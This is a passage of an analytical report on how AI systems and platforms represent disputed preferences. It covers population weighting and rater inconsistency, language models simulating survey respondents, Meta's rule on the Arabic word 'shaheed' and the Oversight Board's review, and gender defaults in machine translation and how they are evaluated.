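Each row of the table estimates a preference distribution, P(y | x, g), which is the share of reference population g that would give answer y to question x. If x is the gender version of the post and g is the American public, the estimates are 0.479 for hard moderation, 0.340 for soft moderation and 0.181 for doing nothing.

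None of these numbers exists until someone chooses g. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works on representing disagreement in AI systems, argue that any claim to reflect human preferences has to name the people it refers to. The ten-country average shows why. It combines the national distributions according to the formula

P(y | x) = Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g),

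where w(g) is the weight of each country and the weights add up to 1. Since the samples were about the same size, Slovakia counts for as much as the United States. Averaging only France and the United States in this way gives 69.1% for hard moderation. But the United States has about five times as many people, and weighting the two countries by population gives about 60.4%. Nobody's opinion has changed between the two calculations.

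Population may not be the right basis for the weights. Theocharis and colleagues found that X users were less likely to want hard moderation and Facebook users more likely, and that heavy users of social media were less likely to want it than light users. A rule that reflects the views of the people who post most on X would therefore be more permissive than one that reflects the views of everyone in the country, including people who have left X or never joined.

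Even with the right population, a system can match the overall distribution and be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and two options, A and B. In the first group 80% of people prefer A, and in the second 20% do, so A has 50% support overall. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its overall prediction is still 50%.

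The total variation distance measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the whole population the distance is zero. For the first group it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, and for the second group it is the same. A company that checked only the whole population would find no error, even though the model had swapped the two groups' shares.

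Wu and Bodhwani invented this example to show that such an error is possible, so it is not evidence of how often the error happens. Checking each group separately would help guard against it, but the groups soon become too small. Dividing the 430 Americans who saw the gender version by sex and into five age bands would leave about 43 people in each group, with a margin of error of around 15 points. With groups that small, apparent differences between them can easily be due to chance.

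### Whether people would give the same answer twice

Theocharis and colleagues asked each person about the post once, so they could not test whether the answers were stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for instability in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. They paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

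The PluriHarms figure needs correcting. In four of the seven pairs of requests it rests on, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so some difference in the scores was appropriate. On the three equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

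Some of the inconsistency concerns questions that people have no reason to hold a view on. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A call to get rid of "filthy animals" gives people much more to react to, so their answers about it are probably more consistent. Their answers may be less consistent on the finer choice between removing the post and only showing it to fewer people.

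Random errors in people's answers would not explain away the differences between countries, because such errors make countries look more alike than they are. The survey recorded 56.1% of Americans and 82.1% of French people as favouring hard moderation. If one person in ten in each country had given the opposite of their settled answer, the true figures would be 57.6% and 90.1%. As long as fewer than half of the answers are errors, they also cannot turn a majority into a minority.

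Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous, and Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of them. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this link may be mechanical, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. It also removes many of the more permissive raters, which changes the reference population. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better models.

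### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys in ten countries are expensive, and covering the missing countries and small subgroups would cost far more. Some companies and researchers now ask a language model to answer survey questions as if it were a person of a given age, sex, education and country. If this worked, a platform could estimate the distribution of preferences in any population.

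*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested the idea on ten questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models received the demographic profiles of real respondents and predicted how each had answered. The baseline for comparison was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a similar profile.

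The models reproduced overall shares fairly well when asked for the probability of each answer. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones, they scored 0.011 to 0.023 on the American questions. On the international questions, the models that gave usable output scored about 0.04. They did much worse when asked for a single answer per person, scoring 0.23 to 0.38 on the international questions.

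The models were poor at predicting individuals' answers. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models, giving single answers, were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table, at 58.9%.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, typically by a factor of two to four. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. When asked whether governments or individuals should provide for people's needs, real respondents with different levels of education differed by under five points, while simulated ones differed by 74. Real data thus show the danger in Wu and Bodhwani's example, though more often as exaggeration than as exact reversal. A platform that relied on such a simulation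 might get the overall support for a rule roughly right but be badly mistaken about who opposes it.

Other tests had similar results. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents in 28 European countries, including their personal values. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the same respondents' real answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers and found that six models produced no one similar to some of the real respondents. Under the main settings, drawing each answer independently at random from the real distribution for that question represented the range of real respondents better than the models did.

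Simulation may also hide disagreement in places where nobody has run a survey. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents' answers had only about 24% of the variance of real World Values Survey answers. The figure was up to 70% on homosexuality in Singapore, apparently because the models identified the subject as contested there.

None of these studies covered hateful posts, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. Kumagae and Kaneko got somewhat better coverage from stronger models, but in Chen and colleagues' test, the more capable Claude model exaggerated group differences more than the smaller one. Suchecki and Florès cite an earlier European test that may provide the most relevant figure for the countries Theocharis and colleagues left out. In that test, telling the model a respondent's country raised the typical correlation between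 simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. That correlation is too weak for a platform to tell from it whether a country resembles France or the United States.

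## Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed"

The survey's hateful post was recognisably an attack in every translation, but words of respect can be harder to translate. For years Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for anyone on its list of dangerous people. It translated the word as "martyr", which it treated as praise.

In a request for advice on the rule, Meta (2023) estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The estimate came from the impressions of policy staff and content reviewers, because Meta had not run a statistical comparison of words. Meta had also analysed two months of decisions, from November 2021 to January 2022, and found that the word was the largest category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, but it gave no numbers.

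### How a translation became a rule

Meta's list covers terrorist groups, hate groups, criminal organisations, their prominent members, and people who have carried out certain attacks. Meta keeps the list secret. It is based partly on United States government lists, so it includes drug traffickers as well as members of Hamas. Until December 2023 the policy banned praise of anyone on the list. The published policy's examples of praise included "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", about the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Arabic version used the same example, translating "martyr" as "shaheed".

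Meta reasoned that calling someone "shaheed" is praise because the word means "martyr", and a martyr is someone who suffered or died for a justified cause. This is a fair account of the English word, but Meta conceded that "shaheed" has no direct English equivalent.

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), the opinion that led Meta to change the rule, describes the word's various meanings. It can mean "to bear witness". People also use it for those who die in war, in a natural disaster or while performing a religious duty, and for both victims of terrorism and terrorists. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosque shootings. In some places "Shaheed" is a first name or a surname.

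Many other languages have borrowed the word. Meta found that reporters in Pakistan use it for people on the list whose violent ideology they do not share. The English translation therefore adds approval that the original may not contain, much as a translator can add a gender that the original leaves open. But some speakers do use the word to express approval. Experts told Meta that people generally think well of someone described as "shaheed", although in some contexts the word has lost its connection with praise. A moderator who sees only the word can't tell whether the speaker approves of the person.

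Meta's policy normally lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those on the list. Meta did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed", because it considered the word always to be praise and therefore never neutral. A newspaper could quote a mourner who used the word, but could not use it itself. Each violation brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension sooner than an ordinary one. Pages, the accounts that organisations such as news outlets use, reached the limits earlier than personal profiles.

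The Oversight Board pointed out that the rule would have required Meta to remove a complaint about the state of a local road if the road's name contained "shaheed" and the name of a listed person. This is over-enforcement, the removal of content that a rule was not meant to cover. The Board also expected Meta to remove some posts by mistake, such as one in which a family calls a murdered relative "shaheed" and names the listed attackers.

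The rule mainly burdens people who write in Arabic or in a language that has borrowed the word. An English-speaking reporter can leave out "martyr" without giving offence, whereas Meta acknowledged that cultural norms sometimes require "shaheed" even in neutral news. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* cites an earlier independent review, which found that Meta's policies harmed Arabic speakers' freedom of expression.

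The old rule's one merit as a specification was that moderators only had to establish whom a post called "shaheed" and whether that person was on the list, without guessing the writer's intent. Users could not check their own posts this way because they could not see the list.

### Three options and no agreement inside Meta

Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020. It consulted 44 outside parties, including linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism experts and free speech advocates. They did not agree on whether calling a listed person "shaheed" has real-world effects, and Meta had no concrete data linking such speech to violence.

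Meta did find three court cases that linked the word to terrorist offences. In the Danish and American cases, the defendants had written that they wanted to die as a "shaheed", which is different from mourning someone already dead. The Israeli case is closer to the dispute, because the court convicted a poet of incitement over a video whose soundtrack included a line about following "the caravan of martyrs".

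The review produced two alternatives to the ban, but Meta adopted neither. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board to consider three options. The first was to keep the ban. The second was to allow the word only in a recognised context, such as news reporting or academic debate, and only if the post contained no other praise or signal of violence. The third and most permissive was to allow it in any context unless the post contained other praise, support or a signal of violence.

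The two alternatives differ mainly over posts that give no context, such as one containing only a listed person's name, the word "shaheed" and a date of death. Under the stricter alternative, moderators would remove this post because it lacks a recognised context. Under the other, they would look only for praise or violence, and would normally leave it up. Meta expected the stricter alternative to cost more and produce more errors, because moderators would have to work out the context of every post.

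Meta proposed six signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, military language, a reference to arson or looting, a reference to a known violent incident, and a call for violence against people. In March 2024 the Oversight Board recommended the most permissive option, with only three of these signals. It kept the two about weapons and narrowed "known violent incident" to events that Meta has designated, such as terrorist attacks. It rejected military language and references to arson or looting as too broad, and calls for violence as unnecessary because another policy already bans them.

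The Board also wanted the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal is present. News reports on a militant's death often show him armed, which does not make them tributes.

The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It held the opinion back and commissioned a study of how people were using the word during the war. Of more than 12,000 public posts, two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed group or person. The sample is good evidence about ordinary use of the word, but it provides little evidence about the posts in dispute, because it contains only posts that were still on the platforms and Meta was removing those that called listed people "shaheed".

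### Three posts under the old rule and the new one

Three invented posts about a dead commander, Samir, who is on Meta's list, show what the recommendation changes.

| Post | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper writes in its own voice, "Shaheed Samir was buried this morning." | Remove | Keep, even with a photograph of him armed |
| A neighbour writes, "God have mercy on the shaheed Samir and comfort his mother." | Remove | The word is no longer a reason to remove it, but another rule may apply |
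| An admirer posts a picture of Samir holding a rifle, with the caption "Our shaheed". | Remove | Remove |

The exception for reporting covers the newspaper's post. In the admirer's post, the rifle is a signal of violence, and nothing suggests reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation. If the admirer had celebrated one of Samir's attacks as an achievement, Meta would remove the post as glorification, even without the rifle or the word "shaheed".

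The neighbour's condolences are the hard case. They contain none of the three signals, but when Meta dropped its ban on "praise" in December 2023, it banned unclear references to people on the most serious tier of its list. *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, the public version of Meta's policy, counts "positive references that do not glorify the designated entity's violence or hate" as unclear. Under the Board's recommendation, the word "shaheed" alone cannot make a reference unclear. The moderator therefore has to decide whether "God have mercy on Samir" would be a positive reference without that word, and two careful moderators could disagree.

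The old rule treated all three posts the same way, while the new one distinguishes the news report from the armed tribute but requires more judgement. In its first reply to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), Meta worried that moderators working at scale might struggle to tell whether a post showing an armed man was neutral discussion.

Meta then tested the three signals on real posts from the countries where the word is common. In July 2024 it accepted the recommendation in full, reporting that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech. It published no figures from the test. Meta says it had changed its instructions to moderators by October 2024.

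### What a 19.5% rise can show

The best-known measure of the effect comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board's data team counted Facebook and Instagram posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views, and found 19.5% more per day after the change than before. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) gives the same figure in answer to a question about the new policy's impact.

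The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. If the periods cover whole months and all those posts reached the threshold of 50,000 views, the daily count rose from about 72 posts to about 86. These numbers are small for platforms with billions of users because few posts get that many views. A neighbour's condolences would almost never reach the threshold, so the measure leaves out most of the people the old rule affected.

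The comparison has no control group, such as posts containing a similar word whose treatment did not change. Events could explain some or all of the rise. Israeli forces killed Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October 2024, at the start of the second period, and the wars in Gaza and Lebanon gave people many other reasons to write about the dead. Changes in how Meta's feeds spread posts could also have led more of them to exceed 50,000 views.

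Even if the new rule caused the whole increase, the figure would not show whether moderation became more accurate. The team counted every post containing the word, including those about people who were never on the list. It did not measure harm or report how many of the additional posts were news, mourning or tributes to killers. The 19.5% rise is therefore consistent both with supporters' expectation that Meta would stop removing legitimate speech and with opponents' expectation that it would start allowing glorification.

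In its statement welcoming Meta's decision, the Oversight Board said that the ban had led to unfair removals for millions of users, but it gave no source for that number. How many users the ban affected and how much the change helped are therefore less certain than the announcements suggest. Meta's own admissions still leave little doubt that it removed a good deal of harmless speech under the old rule.

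### Objections from opposite sides

CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism on social media, opposed the change. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) accepts that Meta should not remove legitimate uses of the word. But it argues that people also use the word to praise attacks on Jews, and that the policies the Board relies on to catch such praise do not work well. In 2023 CyberWell examined 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that it had flagged as probably antisemitic. It found that some posts praising listed people were still up despite the ban. Shortly before the Board's opinion, it found more, including tributes to two Hamas commanders.

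CyberWell started from posts it already suspected, so its sample can't show how often "shaheed" glorifies violence. The sample does show that Meta was failing to enforce a fairly simple rule, so it is reasonable to doubt that Meta will enforce a subtler one. The evidence also weakens the case for the ban, which was restricting harmless speech without reliably removing the tributes that were supposed to justify it.

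Another objection is that propaganda outlets could exploit the exception for news by passing their posts off as reporting. Harash raised this concern in *Language Matters*, written for the media watchdog HonestReporting months before Sinwar's death. Harash imagined posts about Sinwar's funeral that showed Hamas flags and men with AK-47s above the caption "Thousands mourn the shaheed [martyr] Yahya Sinwar."

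Meta's other rules partly address this. Groups on the list may not have accounts, and nobody else may spread official communications on their behalf. But these rules don't settle the case of an outlet that merely sympathises with Hamas. Its caption could be true and worded like any news agency's, so the moderator would have to infer admiration from something other than the text. Some posts intended as praise will probably stay up for this reason.

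Some of the people the Oversight Board consulted feared that many tributes, each fairly mild, could together make terrorism seem normal. The Board replied that Meta would still remove glorification, support, incitement, hate speech and unclear references, and would keep using a database shared between companies to find known terrorist material. It judged that the ban's "very tangible" damage to freedom of expression outweighed the possible cumulative harm.

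The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the Board's opinion but called Meta's reply vague. Meta had promised to publish examples of unclear references but had not said when, and it had not explained how moderators would apply the new rule in practice. It also refused to publish its list or even the number of names on it, arguing that such totals would mean little without the list itself.

SMEX was responding to Meta's first reply, before the company accepted the main recommendation in full, but its complaint still largely applies. The Board had said it would count that recommendation as implemented once Meta's public rules set out the three signals, and Meta expected to make the change in 2025. In October 2026 the public policy still did not mention "shaheed" or the three signals, or give an example of an unclear reference. It did state that Meta would remove a post by default if the user's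 intention was unclear, but the neighbour who wants to offer condolences can't tell from it whether she may use the word.

### Human rights standards instead of a count of preferences

The Oversight Board assessed the ban under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and did not try to find out how many people wanted it. The Covenant binds states, but the Board relied on it because Meta has voluntarily committed itself to respecting human rights. Article 19 allows a restriction on speech only if it passes three tests. People must be able to find and understand the rule, the rule must serve a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. The third test requires that no less intrusive measure would work and that the rule does not restrict speech excessively for what it protects.

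The Oversight Board accepted that preventing violence is a legitimate aim, since it protects other people's right to life, but found the ban neither necessary nor proportionate. Meta could pursue the same aim by removing posts containing the word only when they glorified violence or carried one of the three signals. The Board also held that people have an equal right to free expression whatever their language or religion, and that the ban affected Arabic speakers and Muslims most.

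This method let the Board decide even though nobody knew how preferences were distributed. The Board received 101 public comments, of which 72 came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. A count of those for and against would have mostly reflected the views of interested North Americans. The Board cited no opinion poll of Arabic speakers.

A proper worldwide poll would have had a different weakness. Most of Meta's users never write "shaheed" and would lose nothing from a ban, so they could easily outvote the people who need the word to mourn their dead. Victims of terrorism are also a minority, and a majority could ignore them just as easily. A rights-based standard requires the decision-maker to consider what each group could lose, however small the group is. It also produces written reasons, so an opponent can say which step is wrong.

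Some Board members were not persuaded and wanted to keep the ban, because terrorist groups do use the word to honour killers and this can attract recruits. Others pointed out that nobody had adequate data on the harm the word causes or on how many harmless posts Meta was removing, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Some favoured the option that would have allowed the word only in recognised contexts. The dissenting members had the same standards and evidence as the majority.

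The disagreement is largely about who has to prove their case when evidence is missing. Human rights law usually puts the burden on whoever restricts speech, which favours the majority's view. But those standards were written for governments that can imprison people. The Board concedes that a private company may sometimes restrict more speech than a state could, so the treaty does not settle how cautious Meta should be.

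According to NDTV, the Board's co-chair, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said the evidence suggests that censorship can marginalise whole populations "while not improving safety at all". The Board's opinion supports only the weaker claim that no research had shown a concrete causal connection between the word and violence. Nobody had shown that the ban did nothing to prevent violence, either.

People can also accept the universal rights in the treaty and still object to whom the rule covers, which depends heavily on the United States government. The new rule, like the old one, applies to the people on Meta's list, and Meta will not consider removing a group while that government designates it a terrorist organisation. SMEX considers this link to American policy biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers. The Board asked Meta to explain and audit the list, but left Meta in charge of it.

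The procedure has a similar weakness. The Board meets some of the requirements of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' specified governance. It has a charter, it publishes its reasons, and Meta must reply within 60 days. However, Facebook users in Cairo or Karachi can't vote on its members, and its opinion on "shaheed" was advisory, so Meta could have rejected it.

The Board recommended that Meta publish data on how accurately moderators and software enforce the policy in different languages or regions. Meta replied that it did not intend to collect and share such data. An Arabic speaker who is willing to accept the new rule, though she would have preferred another, therefore cannot find out whether Meta applies it to her posts as carefully as it applies its rules to posts in English.

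## Translating a sentence that leaves gender open

A translation can add a person's gender, much as "martyr" could add approval to "shaheed". In the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", the pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The usual English translations, "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", both specify a gender that the Turkish leaves open.

A translator into English can leave gender open, because many speakers accept "they are a doctor". This is harder in Italian. "The doctor is tired" doesn't mark gender, but the Italian is "il dottore è stanco" for a man and "la dottoressa è stanca" for a woman, with a different article, noun and adjective.

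English often leaves gender open. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) report that a linguist labelled 1,559 references to people in a set of English sentences, and that the context left gender open in 909 of these references (58%). They include words such as "I" and "you", whose gender matters in Italian only when an adjective or participle has to agree with them.

Sometimes more information would settle the gender. A patient who writes "the doctor is tired" about her own doctor knows whether the doctor is a woman, but the translation system lacks this information. But a handbook that begins "the doctor must listen to the patient" refers to no particular doctor, so no further information could supply a gender. The translator has to decide how to refer to doctors in general, and people disagree about that.

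### Five policies for the same doctor

| Policy | "O bir doktor" into English | "The doctor is tired" into Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine default | He is a doctor | Il dottore è stanco |
| Likelier form | "He" or "she", whichever the training text favours | Masculine or feminine, on the same basis |
| Both forms | She is a doctor / He is a doctor | La dottoressa è stanca / Il dottore è stanco |
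| Neutral rewording | They are a doctor | Il personale medico è stanco ("the medical staff is tired") |
| Ask the user | One of the above, after an answer | One of the above, after an answer |

Defenders of the masculine default regard it as the unmarked form. Spain's language academy, the Real Academia Española, has long held that the Spanish masculine can refer to men and women together. This defence suits the handbook better than the patient's letter, where a masculine form would mislead readers about a particular woman. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) object to using the masculine even for people in general, because they think it reinforces stereotypes and marginalises other genders.

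A system that picks the likelier form will also often write "he", but it uses whichever gender its training text most often pairs with the word. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, cite the translation of "the nurse" into the Spanish feminine "enfermera". They object that such choices perpetuate stereotypes.

The policy also distorts the statistics it relies on. Suppose 60% of the doctors people write about are men. A system that always picks the likelier form will be right 60% of the time, but every doctor in its translations will be a man. A system that picks at random in the same proportions would keep women at 40%, but it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and could translate the same sentence differently on different days.

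In December 2018 Google Translate began translating the Turkish "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". It also began to offer both genders for single English words translated into Italian, French, Spanish or Portuguese. Offering only these two forms leaves out non-binary people, and the guidelines that Savoldi and colleagues gave to translation models rule out double forms. Russian speakers consider "vrachikha", a feminine word for a doctor, rude, and commonly use the masculine "vrach" for women too, so a system that automatically offered both words would include an insulting one.

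A neutral rewording avoids assigning a gender but can change the meaning. "The medical staff is tired", for example, is no longer about one doctor. Professional translators have this problem too. In Savoldi and colleagues' dataset, a neutral Spanish version of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" begins "Hay pensionistas que" ("there are pensioners who"). This changes a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them.

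Other critics want translations to make more genders visible instead of removing gender. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) describes a workshop where one group preferred a system that adds a new gender to German, because the group favoured including gender over omitting it.

Asking the user works for the patient, who knows her doctor, but not for the handbook or for someone who is reading a stranger's letter and doesn't know who the doctor is. Each question also interrupts the user, who may only want the gist.

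### What systems do when nobody chooses

Rescigno and colleagues used two models, TowerInstruct-7B and mBART, to translate their English sentences into Italian. They counted how often each model chose the masculine or the feminine for a person whose gender the English left open. TowerInstruct chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART chose the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. Because either gender gives an acceptable sentence, Rescigno and colleagues treat the lopsided pattern as the bias and don't count each choice as an error.

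In one case TowerInstruct gave the same person two genders. It translated "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" into Italian with the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice".

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues used WinoMT, a standard set of English sentences that each contain an occupation and a pronoun. They removed the clue to gender by changing the pronoun to "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They tested three models of the same size. TowerBase is Meta's Llama 2 further trained on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained to follow translation instructions.

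Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested the opposite direction with 3,950 scenarios for translation into English from six languages whose pronouns do not mark gender (Turkish, Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani). GPT-4 drafted 3,436 of the English originals and people wrote the other 514. The context settles the pronoun in 1,567 scenarios and gives no clue in 790. In the remaining 1,593, a stereotype might influence the choice. One of the Turkish examples means "Sally and Adam are rivals. He or she runs faster." Google Translate and GPT-4 both translated the second sentence as "He runs faster."

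| Study | System | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescigno and colleagues | TowerInstruct | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Rescigno and colleagues | mBART | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Manna and colleagues | Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Manna and colleagues | TowerBase | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Manna and colleagues | TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Zahraei and Emami | Google Translate | 75.3% | 19.5% |
| Zahraei and Emami | GPT-4 | 60.2% | 22.3% |

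Every system preferred the masculine. Google Translate did so even in scenarios about traits associated with women, where it wrote "he" 70.6% of the time and "she" 25.5%. The first five rows count only translations that marked a gender. The last two rows cover the scenarios that invite a stereotype, and their percentages do not add up to 100% because the systems sometimes wrote "they", "one" or something else. The rates depend on the test sentences, which is probably why TowerInstruct appears twice with different results.

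These results are also the best evidence in this report of what became of Google's paired translations. Google Translate used "he" or "she" in about 95% of the scenarios that invite a stereotype. But those sentences name two people and are longer than "o bir doktor", so the 2018 feature may never have covered them. Visitors to the website may also see different translations from those in the tests. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, ran Google Translate through Google Sheets and noticed that the ordinary interface gave different translations. It is therefore unclear how often the website still offers a pair.

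None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest system tested was ChatGPT, which Manna and colleagues used for two illustrations in September 2025. It translated "housekeeper" into Italian as feminine although the English sentence had "he", and "farmer" as masculine although the sentence had "she". A system that ignores these pronouns is unlikely to be even-handed when a sentence gives no clue to gender, but two examples chosen to illustrate a problem cannot show how common it is.

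Training can change the default. In Manna and colleagues' test, instruction training cut the masculine share by about ten percentage points. Zahraei and Emami trained mBART-50 to write "one" whenever the gender was open, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster." On new scenarios likely to prompt a stereotype, the trained model used a neutral pronoun 93.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4. Its general translation quality fell slightly.

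Zahraei and Emami preferred "one" to "they" because readers might take "they" to mean both people. But "they" works better for "o bir doktor", because "they are a doctor" is fairly clear, while "one is a doctor" leaves the reader wondering "one of whom?" Even people who agree that a translation should be neutral would still have to agree on which pronoun to use in different sentences.

Writing gender-neutral Italian is harder still. Savoldi and colleagues built the mGeNTE dataset from European Parliament proceedings, with 1,500 English sentences to translate into each of Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half the sentences leave gender open. Five openly available models had to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The models usually chose the right label, but they often wrote a gendered translation of a sentence they had just labelled neutral. Larger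 models did better, especially with detailed instructions, and newer models may have closed much of the gap.

### Scoring a translation when two are right

A standard test of gender in translation uses an answer key to measure how often a system gets the gender right. In "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", for example, the mechanic should be feminine in Spanish. If "she" is replaced with "they", either gender is correct. A key that accepts only one would then mark some good translations as wrong, but a key that accepts both would give 100% to a system that always makes the mechanic masculine, the same score as a system that alternates.

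Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, measure instead whether a model is uncertain when it should be. They draw 128 translations of each sentence from the model and calculate how much these vary. The basic measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of translations in group c. If the groups are masculine and feminine, H is 0 when all 128 translations have the same gender and 1 when they split evenly. An unbiased model should have low entropy for "she" and high entropy for "they".

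With the mechanic, an older free model called OPUS-MT did the opposite, varying the gender more when the English specified it than when the English left it open. For "she", 43 of its 128 Spanish translations had a feminine mechanic. If the other 85 were masculine, the entropy was about 0.92. For "they", every mechanic was masculine in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, so the entropy was 0.

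Staliūnaitė and colleagues' main measure compares the meanings of whole translations instead of sorting them by the gender of the noun, so it can detect gender in other words, such as a feminine verb in a Russian sentence with a masculine noun. On this measure, the Spanish and French models translated better overall than the Ukrainian and Russian ones, but their output varied less when gender was open than when it was clear. The output of most Ukrainian and Russian models varied more when gender was open, as expected of an unbiased model.

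The measure also revealed an overcorrection. After Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied a method for removing bias, every Ukrainian translation of the "they" sentence used the feminine form for the mechanic. The model had exchanged one default for another, although counting only feminine forms would have made this look like progress.

Entropy isn't enough to decide which policy is right, though. A model that always found a neutral wording would have a gender entropy of 0, just like one that always wrote the masculine. An even split is also a debatable target, since someone might want translations to reflect the real share of women among mechanics. And the user normally sees only one translation, whose gender is still arbitrary even if the model could have produced the other.

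A single reference translation works no better for neutral wordings. Savoldi and colleagues had three professional translators neutralise the same 200 sentences in each language. Their neutral wordings were identical in only 9.3% of cases for German, 11% for Spanish and 14.9% for Greek. A word-for-word comparison with one translator's version would penalise the other two. Savoldi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to judge whether a translation was neutral, and it was right on 92% of 1,000 outputs that people had checked. But a check for neutrality alone could approve "there are pensioners who", so someone has to check the meaning separately.

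Researchers can easily slip back into using an answer key. Rescigno and colleagues report that 173 of TowerInstruct's 544 masculine forms (31.8%) were correct. That total includes 215 masculine forms for people whose gender was open, which they call acceptable in the same study. Without those 215, the figure would be about 53%.

### Very little evidence about what speakers want

A company that wanted to follow its users' preferences would find little agreement among them. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 49 queer people about how translation systems should treat pronouns and summarized the answers as "There is no clear consensus!" At the German workshop, the vote split evenly between neutral language and forms that explicitly include more genders (reported n = 20). When three groups each had to choose a strategy, they chose three different ones.

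These studies are useful because they asked people whom translation systems often misgender, but they are very small and do not show what Turkish or Italian speakers in general would prefer. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on ordinary users, reports that little is known about those users' needs and that studies involving them are still rare.

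Even experiments with users may not measure their preferences. In *What the Harm?* (2024), participants edited the same translations twice, once for each gender, so that the researchers could isolate any extra effort. This can show who has to do extra work because of a default, but not which policy people want. For gender in translation, then, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' claim that nobody knows how preferences are distributed is almost literally true.

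### When only one version can appear

In a translation window, people don't need to agree, because the system can show the alternatives and let each person choose. The patient sees both Italian sentences, picks "la dottoressa è stanca" and sends her letter. Lauscher and colleagues recommend something similar for pronouns, with settings that people can adjust to their needs.

Longer texts make this harder, because the number of complete versions doubles with each person whose gender is open. A text that mentions three such people has eight versions, and one that mentions ten has 1,024. A system can avoid the long list by letting the user choose a gender for each person, as long as the user knows who those people are.

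Settings also raise the question of who should control them. A translation affects the writer, the reader and the person it describes, and they may want different things. A reader who prefers neutral language could set the system to remove every "she", including one that matters to the woman described, who may not be using the system.

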